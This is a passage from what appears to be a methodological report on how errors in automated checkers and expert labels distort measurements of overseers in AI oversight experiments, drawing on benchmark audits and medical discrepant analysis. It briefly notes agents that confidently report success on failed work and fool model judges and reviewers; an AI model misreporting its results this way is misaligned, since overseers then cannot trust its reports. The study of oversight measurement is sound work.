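| 10% | 90% | 74% | 8 points |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 6 points |
| 30% | 70% | 62% | 4 points |

These rates are realistic. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts disagreed with 9.8% to 30.5% of the verdicts, depending on the benchmark. In machine-learning theory, labels that flip at random like this are called random classification noise, a model that *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) credits to Angluin and Laird.

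An experimenter who knows *e* can solve the formula for the true result. With a 20% error rate, a measured 68% corresponds to a true 80%. Medical statisticians make similar corrections when they evaluate a diagnostic test against an imperfect reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two published methods, both of which require the reference's error rates to be known. The correction also magnifies sampling error. At a 30% error rate it divides by 0.4, so a margin of ±5 points becomes ±12.5. *e* also has to be measured on the episodes in the experiment, because the same checker can have very different error rates on different agents.

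When a checker's errors are mostly of one kind, they can make an overseer's error rate on good or bad work look much higher than the checker's overall accuracy suggests. For example, a perfect overseer would score 95.5% against Tool-Veritas's checker but would appear to have accepted 26% of the bad work, because all of the checker's errors were good work marked as failed. For the fail verdicts examined in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the figure would be 10.7%.

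### Errors gathered on the hard episodes

The formula uses a single error rate, but there is some evidence that false fails are more common on tasks that agents rarely solve. Suppose an experiment has 800 routine episodes, on which the checker is wrong 2% of the time, and 200 hard ones, on which it is wrong 30% of the time. That makes 76 wrong verdicts, or 7.6% overall. Two overseers, A and B, are equally accurate on the routine episodes, but on the hard ones A is right 75% of the time and B 60%. Within each group of episodes, the checker's errors are unrelated to the overseers' errors.

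| Accuracy on the 200 hard episodes | Overseer A | Overseer B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Measured, if the 7.6% were spread evenly | 71.2% | 58.5% | 12.7 points |
| Measured, with 30% of hard verdicts wrong | 60% | 54% | 6 points |

Over all 1,000 episodes, the true gap of 3 points is measured as 1.2. Knowing the average error rate doesn't help much. An experimenter who corrected the 6-point gap using the overall error rate of 7.6% would get about 7 points, less than half its true size.

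For any set of groups, with *e* the checker's error rate in a group and *d* the true gap there,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-2\bar e)\,\bar d - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,d)$$

where the averages and the covariance weight each group by its size. In the example this is 2.54 − 1.34 = 1.2 points. The covariance is positive when the checker errs most where the overseers differ most. If the overseers differed only on the routine episodes, it would be negative and concentration would help: a 15-point gap there would appear as 14.4 points.

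Concentrated errors can also produce a false finding. Suppose some form of help raises an overseer's accuracy by 15 points on both routine and hard episodes. The measured gain would be 14.4 points on the routine episodes and 6 on the hard ones. This difference comes entirely from the checker's errors, but the researchers might well report that the help mostly stops working on hard episodes, which would be an important result about scalable oversight if it were true.

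The 30% in this example is an assumption, but a plausible one. In Zhang and colleagues' study, roughly a quarter of the fail verdicts on coding tasks that a small model never solved appeared to be false.

A smaller gap takes more episodes to detect. Wrong verdicts change which overseer gets credit for a disagreement but not how often the two disagree, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. If A and B make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 45% of the hard episodes. At that rate, an experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level would need about 155 hard episodes with perfect verdicts, 215 with evenly spread errors, and 980 with concentrated errors. The 200 in the example are enough if the verdicts are perfect, slightly too few if errors are evenly spread, and about a fifth of the number needed if errors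 are concentrated.

### How a few wrong verdicts reverse a comparison

Scoring more episodes doesn't correct the result if the checker's errors favour one overseer. Suppose two overseers judge the same 400 episodes and disagree on 40. Only these 40 affect the difference between their scores. A is right on 26 and B on 14, so A's true lead is 12 episodes, or 3 percentage points. The checker gives ten wrong verdicts, all among these 40.

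| | Credited to A | Credited to B | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 26 | 14 | A by 3 points |
| Ten wrong verdicts scattered at random | about 23 | about 17 | A by about 1.5 points |
| Ten wrong verdicts, all where A is right | 16 | 24 | B by 2 points |

In the last row B wins, although the checker is wrong on only 2.5% of all episodes. Each wrong verdict moves a point from one overseer to the other and so changes the difference between them by two, which means seven wrong verdicts would have been enough for B to win.

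Errors scattered at random are much less harmful, but about 6% of the ways to scatter ten errors over the 40 episodes still put B ahead, and another 17% produce a tie. Even with perfect verdicts, a split of 26 to 14 is only weak evidence that A is better (*p* = 0.08 on a two-sided sign test).

The last row is an extreme case, but results could plausibly come close to it if A is better than B because A notices the kind of thing the checker's author missed. For example, one test in Elasky and colleagues' coding tasks required a series of dates that was one day too short. An overseer who counts correctly accepts the right answer and loses a point, while one who makes the same mistake as the test's author rejects it and gains a point. An overseer who reproduced all the checker's mistakes would score 100%, while a perfect overseer would score 1 − *e*.

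By the same arithmetic, if the checker is wrong on a share *e* of the episodes, its errors can change the measured difference between two overseers by at most 2*e*. The change is that large only if every error falls on an informative episode and favours the same overseer. A measured lead larger than 2*e* is therefore a real lead on those episodes. To guarantee that a 7-point lead is real, the checker's error rate would have to be below 3.5%, which few of the audited checkers achieve.

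Wrong verdicts can reverse a result in another way when experimenters report how often overseers accept failed work. In an invented example, the checker fails 100 episodes, 20 of them wrongly.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of the 20 episodes that really succeeded | 20 | 8 |
| Accepts, of the 80 that really failed | 10 | 16 |
| Reported acceptance of failed work | 30% | 24% |

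A is better at recognising good work and catching bad work, but scores worse on the reported measure. For this to happen, A only has to be good at recognising successes that the checker marked as failures, and the errors don't need to follow any unusual pattern.

### The same problem in diagnostic tests

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer. They evaluate new diagnostic tests against a reference standard that is often wrong too. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review for radiologists, that an imperfect reference can make a test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two err on the same patients or independently.

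Their example is a study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which used a single PCR test as the reference. PCR can miss early infections, and a CT scan that correctly detected a missed infection would count as a false alarm. The study reported that CT had a specificity of 25%, meaning that it cleared only a quarter of the patients PCR had cleared. The researchers acknowledged that this might be an underestimate.

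*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example of how related errors change the result. In it, 20% of patients have the disease. The reference test misses half of them but gives no false positives. The new test detects 80% of patients with the disease, and the published figures imply that it correctly gives a negative result for 90% of those without it.

| Errors of the new test and the reference among the sick | Measured detection rate (true: 80%) | Measured clearance rate (true: 90%) |
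|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 82.2% |
| Correlated (0.4) | 96% | 84% |

If the "disease" is a failed episode, the reference corresponds to a checker that passes half of all bad work. An overseer who catches 80% of the failures but tends to miss the same ones as the checker would seem to catch 96%. The calculation leaves out the failures that both miss, because the checker has recorded them as successes.

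The effect on comparisons is usually milder. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons of two tests against an imperfect reference and found that the bias in the difference between the tests was fairly small in realistic settings. The bias became strong only when one test's errors closely tracked the reference's and the other's did not, much like the case in which only B shares the checker's blind spots.

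Menten and Lesaffre found more bias when they expressed the comparison as an odds ratio instead of a difference, and the odds ratio was biased even when the errors were unrelated. So an oversight experiment scored against a checker should report differences in percentage points, not odds ratios.

They also simulated studies in which the two tests tended to have different references, and treating those references as perfect caused substantial bias. Oversight researchers would make the equivalent mistake if they compared overseers from two papers that used different checkers, or different versions of the same one.

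Their analysis of real data on two tests for visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, shows that allowing for errors in the reference can change absolute results much more than relative ones. When they treated the reference as perfect, the tests' estimated specificities were 78.3% and 81.5%. Allowing for errors raised both by nearly 13 points, to 91.0% and 94.1%, but the difference between the tests barely changed, from 3.2 points to 3.1. The higher figures depend on experts' opinions of how accurate the reference is, so they aren't direct measurements of the true specificities. Other versions of the analysis put the difference between 1.5 and 5.3 points.

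### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

The closest real case to an oversight comparison is *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which compared two AI judges on the same items. One was JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible label and no text, and the other was GPT-6 Astra. On 240 items from HaluEval, the judges decided whether supplied evidence supported an answer. A team member then reviewed the items on which either judge had disagreed with the benchmark's label, along with a few controls, without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. A language model gave a second reading, and an author settled the cases where the two readings differed. The team replaced 28 of the 240 labels as a result.

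| | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original labels | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy, corrected labels | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Brier score, original labels (lower is better) | 0.176 | 0.245 |
| Brier score, corrected labels | 0.062 | 0.032 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probabilities and the labels. JEV led on this score and two other measures of its probabilities, but the corrections reversed all three results.

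The accuracy result also reversed. In the published counts, the judges disagreed on ten of the 240 items. By the original labels, JEV was right on six of these and GPT-6 on four, but the reviewers found JEV right on two and GPT-6 on eight. So four of the ten original labels were wrong, and all four had counted against GPT-6. Correcting them put GPT-6 ahead, although they were only 1.7% of the 240 labels. But ten items are very few, and GPT-6 was already 1.1 points ahead by the original labels on the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers.

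The other 24 replaced labels were on items where both judges had been marked wrong. These labels had lowered both judges' accuracy equally, so they didn't affect the gap between them. They did affect the Brier scores, because a confident judge is penalized more heavily when a label is wrong. A judge that is 99% sure of the right answer gets a penalty of 1.96 in that case, and one that is 80% sure gets 1.28. GPT-6 was at least 90% sure of 2,883 of the 3,000 answers, compared with 2,491 for JEV. An experimenter who asks overseers for probabilities therefore has to worry about wrong verdicts even on episodes where the overseers agree.

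A large gap in the same study remained after review. On JudgeBench, a harder set of answer pairs, GPT-6 led by 14.6 points with the original labels and by 16.0 according to the reviewers. The corrected accuracies for HaluEval are less certain than this gap because reviewers checked almost none of the items on which both judges had been marked correct, and some of those may also have wrong labels.

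Rankings can also change little when a very high share of labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard contains images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Guo found that 32% of the images in that half had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo then rescored 103 models on the images that contained at least one ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that annotators had found there. The top ten models moved by at most two places, and the old and new rankings of all 103 had a Kendall correlation of 0.93, so only about 3.5% of pairs of models changed order.

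The best model's accuracy rose by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, because two large changes nearly cancelled. The model gained credit on 26% of its original errors and lost it on 13% of its original successes. The lost successes were joint errors, in which the model had named an object that wasn't in the picture. When Guo instead kept the original labels and added the correct ones, the same model's accuracy rose by 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%, on a slightly larger set of images. The ranking was far more stable than the scores, probably because the 103 models differ widely in age and design, so most of their scores are far apart.

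Wrong verdicts are more likely to change the ranking of closely matched systems. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) used a corrected subset of the BIRD benchmark to rescore 16 agents that translate questions into database queries. The agents moved five places in the ranking on average, and some moved as many as nine. Shuffling 16 agents at random would move each about 5.3 places on average, so the original ranking was of little use for many of them.

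In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) rescored the top 30 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified using the results of Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests. Neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, while the new tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's patches that had passed the original tests. Rescoring reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been tied. But removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

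The correction brought out larger differences between the agents. The number statistically indistinguishable from the leader fell from 23 of the 30 with the original tests to five with the stronger ones. This would be expected if wrong verdicts had been hiding real gaps, although the stronger tests make mistakes too.

Wrong verdicts are a bigger problem for agent leaderboards than for most oversight experiments, because each agent produces its own episodes and the checker can be wrong about one agent's work more often than another's. Overseers who judge the same finished episodes are at least scored against the same wrong verdicts.

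This protection disappears if the overseers direct the agent instead of judging finished work. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes how badly such a comparison can go wrong. Princeton's HAL leaderboard ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds (the programs that let a model act as an agent), one written for the benchmark and one general-purpose. On the 41 tasks that involved the database, the general-purpose scaffold scored 13 points lower.

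τ-bench's checker runs only when an episode formally ends, and the general-purpose scaffold often stopped without triggering that ending. The checker graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's episodes but only 51% of the other's, and HAL stored the ungraded ones as failures. When Liu graded them with the benchmark's own rule, the general-purpose scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap became a tie. Much of the gain came from tasks on which an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the score rose only from 28% to 33%.

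A test of a method for directing agents could have the same problem if the method changes how episodes end. Comparing the share of episodes graded in each condition would reveal the problem and take almost no work.

### Conclusions that survive noisy verdicts

If the checker's errors are unrelated to the overseers', the true gap between two overseers is probably larger than the measured one. For example, a 12-point gap measured with a 10% error rate corresponds to a true gap of 15 points. Because these errors shrink the measured gap, an experiment that finds no significant benefit from some form of help may have had too many wrong verdicts to detect a real one. The researchers can't rule this out without knowing how often the checker was wrong on the informative episodes.

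A gap of two or three points between overseers means little when the checker is wrong on 5% or 10% of episodes. Random errors could hide a gap of that size, and errors that favour one overseer could create it.

A checker's errors can distort an overseer's measured absolute accuracy even when they are unrelated to the overseer's own errors. If a developer requires overseers to be right 95% of the time before relying on them, a perfect overseer would fail when scored by a checker with a 10% error rate, because its measured accuracy would be only 90%. The same checker could also pass an overseer who falls well short of 95% but shares most of the checker's mistakes.

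Claims about hard cases are the least reliable, because verdicts on hard episodes are wrong most often and there are usually fewer of these episodes. If 30% of the verdicts on hard episodes are wrong, a perfect overseer will score only about 70% on them. The experimenter needs better labels for those episodes, because running more of them with the same error rate won't raise that score much.

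## What expert re-verification costs and how reliable it is

Better labels usually mean paying qualified people to read the episodes. Suppose *r* reviewers each spend *m* minutes on each of *N* episodes, and a share *d* of the episodes then needs adjudication, which takes *a* further minutes of someone's time. At an hourly rate *w*,

$$\text{cost} = \frac{wN}{60}\,(rm + da)$$

This leaves out training the reviewers and building software to display the episodes.

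### Minutes, rates and totals

The three experts in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* spent a combined 89 hours on 496 episodes, or 10.8 minutes per episode. The paper doesn't say that all three read every episode, and they probably divided up at least some of them. If all three did read every episode, each spent less than four minutes on it, including adjudication, which is very quick for a complete record of an agent's work. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators took about 20 minutes per τ-bench episode and 30 minutes per coding episode, although they had the more detailed job of checking individual errors that a model judge had flagged.

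For *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each of 1,128 episodes in which agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Two senior reviewers then settled the 282 episodes on which the three disagreed, and later re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset. The work took roughly 800 hours, or 43 minutes per episode, which is about ten minutes each time someone read an episode.

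Other reviews took longer. The full-time professionals who checked a model judge's verdicts for *SWE-Cycle* (2026) averaged an hour per coding task. For AgentHorizon, Lù and colleagues report that the annotation company spent 2.9 hours per recording on two stages of review, although the recordings average about 12 minutes. Some of that time probably went into quality control for the dataset, and a simple pass-or-fail decision should take less.

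Published pay rates vary with the skill required. Crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour for writing and validating questions in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), and freelance writers earned about $21 an hour in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). These rates are a lower bound for expert re-verification, since neither job required a software engineer or an accountant. The table below assumes $100 an hour and a study of 2,000 episodes (100 tasks, four agents and five attempts per agent at each task).

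| Review effort taken from | Total time per episode | Hours for 2,000 episodes | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* | 10.8 minutes | 359 | $36,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 43 minutes | 1,418 | $142,000 |
| *SWE-Cycle* | 1 hour | 2,000 | $200,000 |
| Lù and colleagues | 2.9 hours | 5,800 | $580,000 |

One label costs about $71 at the effort shown in the second row. Writing a question for *QuALITY* (2021), one of the two benchmarks Bowman and colleagues used, cost about $2.10.

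Longer tasks cost more to review. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. If reviewing an episode took as long as doing the task, two reviewers would need about 350 hours in total for one attempt at every task. Five agents with three attempts each would take about 5,200 hours, or over half a million dollars at the same rate. Reviewing may well be faster than doing the task, especially when the work is bad, because a reviewer can reject an episode at the first fatal error but has to check every requirement before accepting one.

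Expert review can still take less time than having the overseers judge more episodes. In the earlier example of errors concentrated on hard episodes, detecting overseer A's 15-point lead took 980 hard episodes with the checker's verdicts and 155 with perfect ones. With expert labels that are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the overseers' mistakes, it would take about 240. Labelling those at 43 minutes each takes 170 hours. Using the checker's verdicts instead would require 740 more episodes. If the overseers are people who spend 20 minutes per episode, having both of them judge those would take about 490 hours.

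The comparison changes if the overseers are models. The three best judges that Lù and colleagues tested with tools cost between $0.40 and $0.66 per episode, so judging another 740 episodes would cost less than $500. But extra episodes don't help if the checker's errors favour one overseer.

### How far reviewers agree

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the two human groups gave the same label to 85.6% of the 104 episodes they both reviewed, with κ = 0.59. Cohen's kappa, or κ, measures how far two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce:

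$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect by chance if each reviewer used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels to episodes at random. Most of the 104 episodes were real failures, so even random labels would often match. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 65%, and the two groups' observed agreement was 59% of the way from there to perfect agreement.

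κ depends heavily on how many episodes succeed. Take two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of episodes whatever the mix. If half the episodes are successes, κ is 0.81, but if 95% are successes, it is only 0.45. In *VABench* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 97.4% of episodes for a criterion that nearly every episode met, yet κ was just 0.72. (This was Fleiss' κ, a version for more than two reviewers.) A low κ can therefore come from careful reviewers, and an experimenter should report the raw agreement with it.

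An oversight experiment needs to know something else: how often a reviewer is wrong. Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, estimate this for medical experts from how often they agree. They assume that the experts err independently and are equally accurate on healthy and sick patients. If each reviewer is right with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

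so the experimenter can work back from agreement to *q*. The next table does this for four studies. Two of them are new here: *LPS-Bench* (2026), where two reviewers applied a specific safety criterion to each episode, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), where graduate students judged whether phone-operating agents had succeeded.

| Study | Episodes | Agreement between two reviewers | Implied accuracy of one reviewer |
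|---|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | 216 | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 931 | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | 104 | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,128 | 83.3% | 90.8% |

The figure for the computer-use audit probably understates agreement on ordinary episodes. Its 104 episodes include all 74 on which two model judges had disagreed and only 30 of the 76 on which they had agreed. But the understatement can't be large. Most of the 74 disagreements were about why the agent had failed. The models disagreed about whether the fail verdict was right in only about 11 of the 150 episodes. Even if the human groups had agreed on all 46 episodes they didn't review, their agreement over the full 150 would have been 90%.

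Agreement also depends on what reviewers are asked. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers annotated the same 32 coding episodes. They always agreed on whether the agent had ever observed the relevant behaviour on screen, but agreed less often on whether it had interpreted the problem correctly. Detailed scoring criteria can raise agreement. In *EvoCowork* (2026), three raters scored office documents with rubrics, and their agreement was between 0.969 and 0.994 on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ where 1 also means perfect agreement. However, reviewers can apply a rubric consistently even if it omits something the task required.

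The implied accuracies are probably too high, because reviewers sometimes make the same mistakes. An agent's confident report of success may fool all of them. If errors were independent, the majority of three reviewers who are each 91% accurate would be right about 98% of the time, but shared errors lower that figure.

Re-examining human labels does turn up mistakes. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 web episodes that earlier annotators had marked as successes, and rejected eight. In one of the eight, the agent was supposed to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a mobile screenshot. Sun and colleagues re-examined their 373 candidates and found 18 wrong labels. Neither result gives a general error rate, because both samples were selected and the first result relies on one expert's opinion. But both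 are consistent with METR's finding that maintainers approved only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged.

### What reviewers should and shouldn't see

A reviewer who is unsure and knows the checker's verdict may go along with it. If the verdict is wrong, the expert label repeats the error, and an overseer who made the same mistake is scored as correct. Knowing the verdict can also bias reviewers against it if they expect to find checker errors.

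Many studies reveal the checker's verdict to the experts in some form. In *SWE-Cycle*, the annotators saw the model judge's verdict because their job was to decide whether it was right. A second researcher later checked 48 cases blind and found one discrepancy, which suggests that any bias was small. The computer-use audit hid the models' labels from the human groups, but every episode was a recorded failure, and one of the possible labels was that the checker had wrongly failed the agent.

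OpenAI used a better procedure in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. Engineers formed their own view from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis. An oversight experiment could do much the same with a mixture of passes and fails. Reviewers would record a verdict without seeing the checker's or the overseer's, then read the checker's log and revise their verdict if they had missed something. Keeping both verdicts would show how much the log influenced them.

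Reviewers can judge an episode only from what was recorded. When the computer-use auditors removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 episodes and Claude Sonnet on 13, and agreement between the two models (κ) fell from 0.71 to 0.60. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs, but both models also found fewer false fails, which suggests that the screenshots mattered.

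The final screenshot can't replace the full record of a run. Lù and colleagues gave a model judge only the instruction and the last screenshot, and its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%. People might do better than this model, but they would be missing the same evidence. Experimenters should therefore save screenshots, tool outputs and the final state of files and databases while the agent is running, because they often can't recover them later.

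### Reviewing the checker once

The 2,000-episode study has 100 tasks, each with 20 episodes that share one checker. If two engineers each spent an hour per task reviewing the instructions, reference answer and checker, they would need 200 hours in total. An hour is a reasonable guess for a complicated task. In *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, one example can contain more than 2,000 lines of checking code and take over an hour to inspect. Experts in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) needed 68 minutes on average to compare two evaluation plans and their code.

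Such a review can find wrong reference answers, ambiguous instructions, and tests that demand unstated details. An experimenter who saved the final states can rescore the existing episodes with a repaired checker at almost no cost, at least where the agent's instructions were sound.

The strictest check on a reference answer is to have experts solve the task without seeing that answer. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) did this for 20 tasks and found one where the expert's answer differed from the reference. With so few tasks, the true share of faulty references could be from about 0.1% to 25%.

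Reading a checker is much less useful for finding errors caused by unusual approaches to a task, because the reviewer has to imagine those approaches. For example, a checker for the shortest walking route might look only at the places along the way and so accept driving directions. To find such gaps, *OSWorld 2.0* had two people complete every task, then ran several agents on it and studied their attempts. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), at least two senior reviewers similarly examined each of 100 selected tasks along with agents' attempts at it. They repaired what they could and kept 82 tasks.

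Checkers can make mistakes even after careful review. In *QUEST*, human auditors judged that 97% of a sample of checkers matched their tasks. When they compared 110 of the checkers' verdicts with human judgements, they found two errors, both false passes.

### Using models to find suspect verdicts

Models can also narrow down which episodes experts need to read. A model judge could read all 2,000 episodes for about $800 to $1,300, at $0.40 to $0.66 each. In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues found that the best model judges disagreed with existing checkers on roughly a quarter of desktop episodes. Sending experts only that quarter, at 43 minutes per episode, would cut their time from 1,418 hours to about 355.

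Having experts re-check only the verdicts on which a model judge and the checker disagree saves money, but it means trusting the verdicts on which they agree. Model judges tend to accept failed episodes in which the agent claims success, so they are poor at catching the checker's false passes. On a subset of difficult episodes, most of which had divided the human annotators, the best of 27 model judges was right less than 70% of the time.

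In OpenAI's audit, too, models were more conservative than people about calling tasks broken. Of the 286 flagged tasks, the engineers labelled 249 as broken, while the AI investigators and a researcher, who made the final decision, labelled 200. The two groups differed most over tests that checked too little of the requested feature, the fault that produces false passes.

An experimenter should also avoid screening with the overseer model or a closely related one. If the overseer has made the same mistake as the checker, a similar model will probably make it too, and then no expert will see the error.

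Simple scripts could do some of the work. In the computer-use audit, 36 of the 122 genuine failures involved an agent repeating an action that had no effect. A script could flag these by looking for repeated actions with an unchanged screen, which would let reviewers deal with them quickly. The auditors suggest such a script but haven't tested it, and it would also flag repeated actions on a page that is slow to load.

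### When the experts are no better than the model

Sandwiching assumes that the experts are more capable than the model whose work they judge. If they aren't, their verdicts have the same problem as a checker's. Suppose experts are right on 92% of episodes. An overseer who is right on 95%, with errors unrelated to the experts', would agree with them 87.8% of the time. An overseer who is right on 90% but shares three quarters of the experts' mistakes would agree with them 94% of the time and so appear more accurate. Omurtag and Fenton describe the same problem in medicine, where an imperfect standard causes the most trouble when the new test is supposed to improve on it.

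On the hardest arguments in FindTheFlaws, the best model found more of the faults than the experts did. Professionals can also fail at long software tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 by people with relevant experience. This isn't a success rate, because the rest included unsuitable attempts as well as failures. For some tasks, though, METR had no successful human attempt and had to estimate how long they would take.

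Judging finished work is often easier than producing it, and an experimenter can give reviewers more time than the agent and the overseer had, along with the reference solution, the full final state and permission to run new tests, which neither of them had. The people who swapped the AgentHorizon recordings had an even greater advantage, because they knew in advance which request was really carried out in each one. In these cases better evidence raises the standard, even if the reviewers are no more skilled than the model.

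Without that advantage, a disagreement between an expert and a model shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Evidence from either side that others can check may settle the label. If there is none, the experimenter should mark the outcome as unknown, because scoring the overseer against the expert's opinion would assume that the expert is more reliable than the model, which is in doubt.

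## Re-checking only the disputed episodes

Experimenters can reduce the experts' work by showing them only the episodes on which the overseer and the checker disagree. The expert's decision replaces the checker's verdict as the label for those episodes, and the verdict that the overseer and checker share is the label for the rest. The experimenter then scores the overseer against the combined labels.

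Re-checking only the disputed episodes is appealing because whenever the checker is wrong and the overseer is right, the two disagree, so an expert will read the episode, correct the label and restore the point the overseer deserved. It can also save experts a lot of reading. If the overseer agrees with the checker on 82 of 100 episodes, the expert has only 18 to read.

The trouble comes from joint errors. No expert reads those episodes, so the overseer keeps points it didn't earn.

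### How much joint errors inflate the estimate

Sort *n* episodes into four groups. Both the overseer and the checker are right on *R* of them, only the overseer is right on *O*, only the checker is right on *C*, and both are wrong on *J*. A perfect expert sides with the overseer on *O* and with the checker on *C*, so the overseer's estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{R+J+O}{n} = \underbrace{\frac{R+O}{n}}_{\text{true accuracy}} + \frac{J}{n}$$

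The estimate is therefore too high by exactly the share of joint errors. Without any expert review, the overseer's score is its rate of agreement with the checker:

$$\frac{R+J}{n} = \text{true accuracy} + \frac{J-O}{n}$$

The overseer's score can be too low or too high, depending on whether the checker's errors more often take a point away or add one.

Suppose two overseers, A and B, judge the same 1,000 episodes. The checker is wrong on 100 of them, and each overseer is wrong on 200. A shares 20 of the checker's errors, as we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated, and B shares 80.

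| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the overseer right | 80 | 20 |
| Only the checker right | 180 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |
| Disputed episodes | 260 | 140 |
| **True accuracy** | **80%** | **80%** |
| Agreement with the checker, no review | 74% | 86% |
| Estimate after experts settle the disputes | 82% | 88% |

The review makes A's score more accurate, moving it from six points too low to two points too high, but makes B's less accurate, moving it from six points too high to eight.

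In general, the review brings the estimate closer to the truth only if *O* is more than twice *J*, that is, if the overseer shares fewer than a third of the checker's errors. If the errors are unrelated, any overseer who is right more than two thirds of the time meets this condition. An overseer may fail to meet it by misreading the instructions the same way as the checker's author, or by relying on the same inadequate tests.

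We can't tell from the disputed episodes which case applies. If anything, B's results look more reassuring, because B and the checker disagree less often. At 43 minutes per episode, the figure from Sun and colleagues' study, experts would need about 100 hours to settle B's disputes and about 186 to settle A's. If an overseer copied all of the checker's verdicts, the experts would have nothing to review.

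### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers call this design *discrepant analysis* or *discrepancy analysis*. In the 1990s they often used it to evaluate new tests that detect infections by amplifying the microbe's DNA. The usual reference test was a culture, which can miss infections, so some correct detections counted as false alarms. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) describes the remedy as running further tests on specimens positive on the new test but negative on the reference, then reclassifying the patients whose infection those tests confirmed.

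In an oversight experiment, this one-sided version would mean re-checking only the work that the overseer accepted and the checker failed. Experts would correct the verdict when the checker had wrongly failed good work, but if the checker had wrongly passed bad work that the overseer rejected, the checker's mistake would still count against the overseer.

In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis* (1996), Hadgu criticised the use of the method to evaluate chlamydia tests. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) calculated the bias and found that it usually makes a test look better than it is. Defenders replied that the method's estimates of specificity, at least, were typically less biased than those based on culture. In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu used a typical published example to argue that the method could substantially overestimate both sensitivity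 and specificity.

Hadgu also objected on principle that a test under evaluation should have no part in deciding who has the disease. Discrepant analysis breaks this rule because a patient's recorded status depends on whether the new test agreed with the old one. Under this rule, researchers can still use the new test to choose which patients to examine further, as long as they don't assume that everyone else's status is correct.

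By 2000 the critics had largely won the argument in the journals. In *Discrepant Analysis*, McAdam (2000) worked through a hypothetical example for microbiologists and concluded that the method was inherently biased. Hadgu (2000) agreed in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*.

In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic tests, asked its advisory panels how manufacturers should handle discrepant results. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises against using results revised in this way and calls the practice "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference.

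The guidance includes an example with 220 patients. A new test agrees with an imperfect comparison test on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A perfect reference test on the other nine shows that the new test was right on eight and the comparison test on one. Adding those eight to the 211 makes the new test appear right on 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong on seven of the 211, whom nobody retested, so the new test is actually right on only 212 patients, or 96.4%, which is much closer to the original agreement rate than to the revised one.

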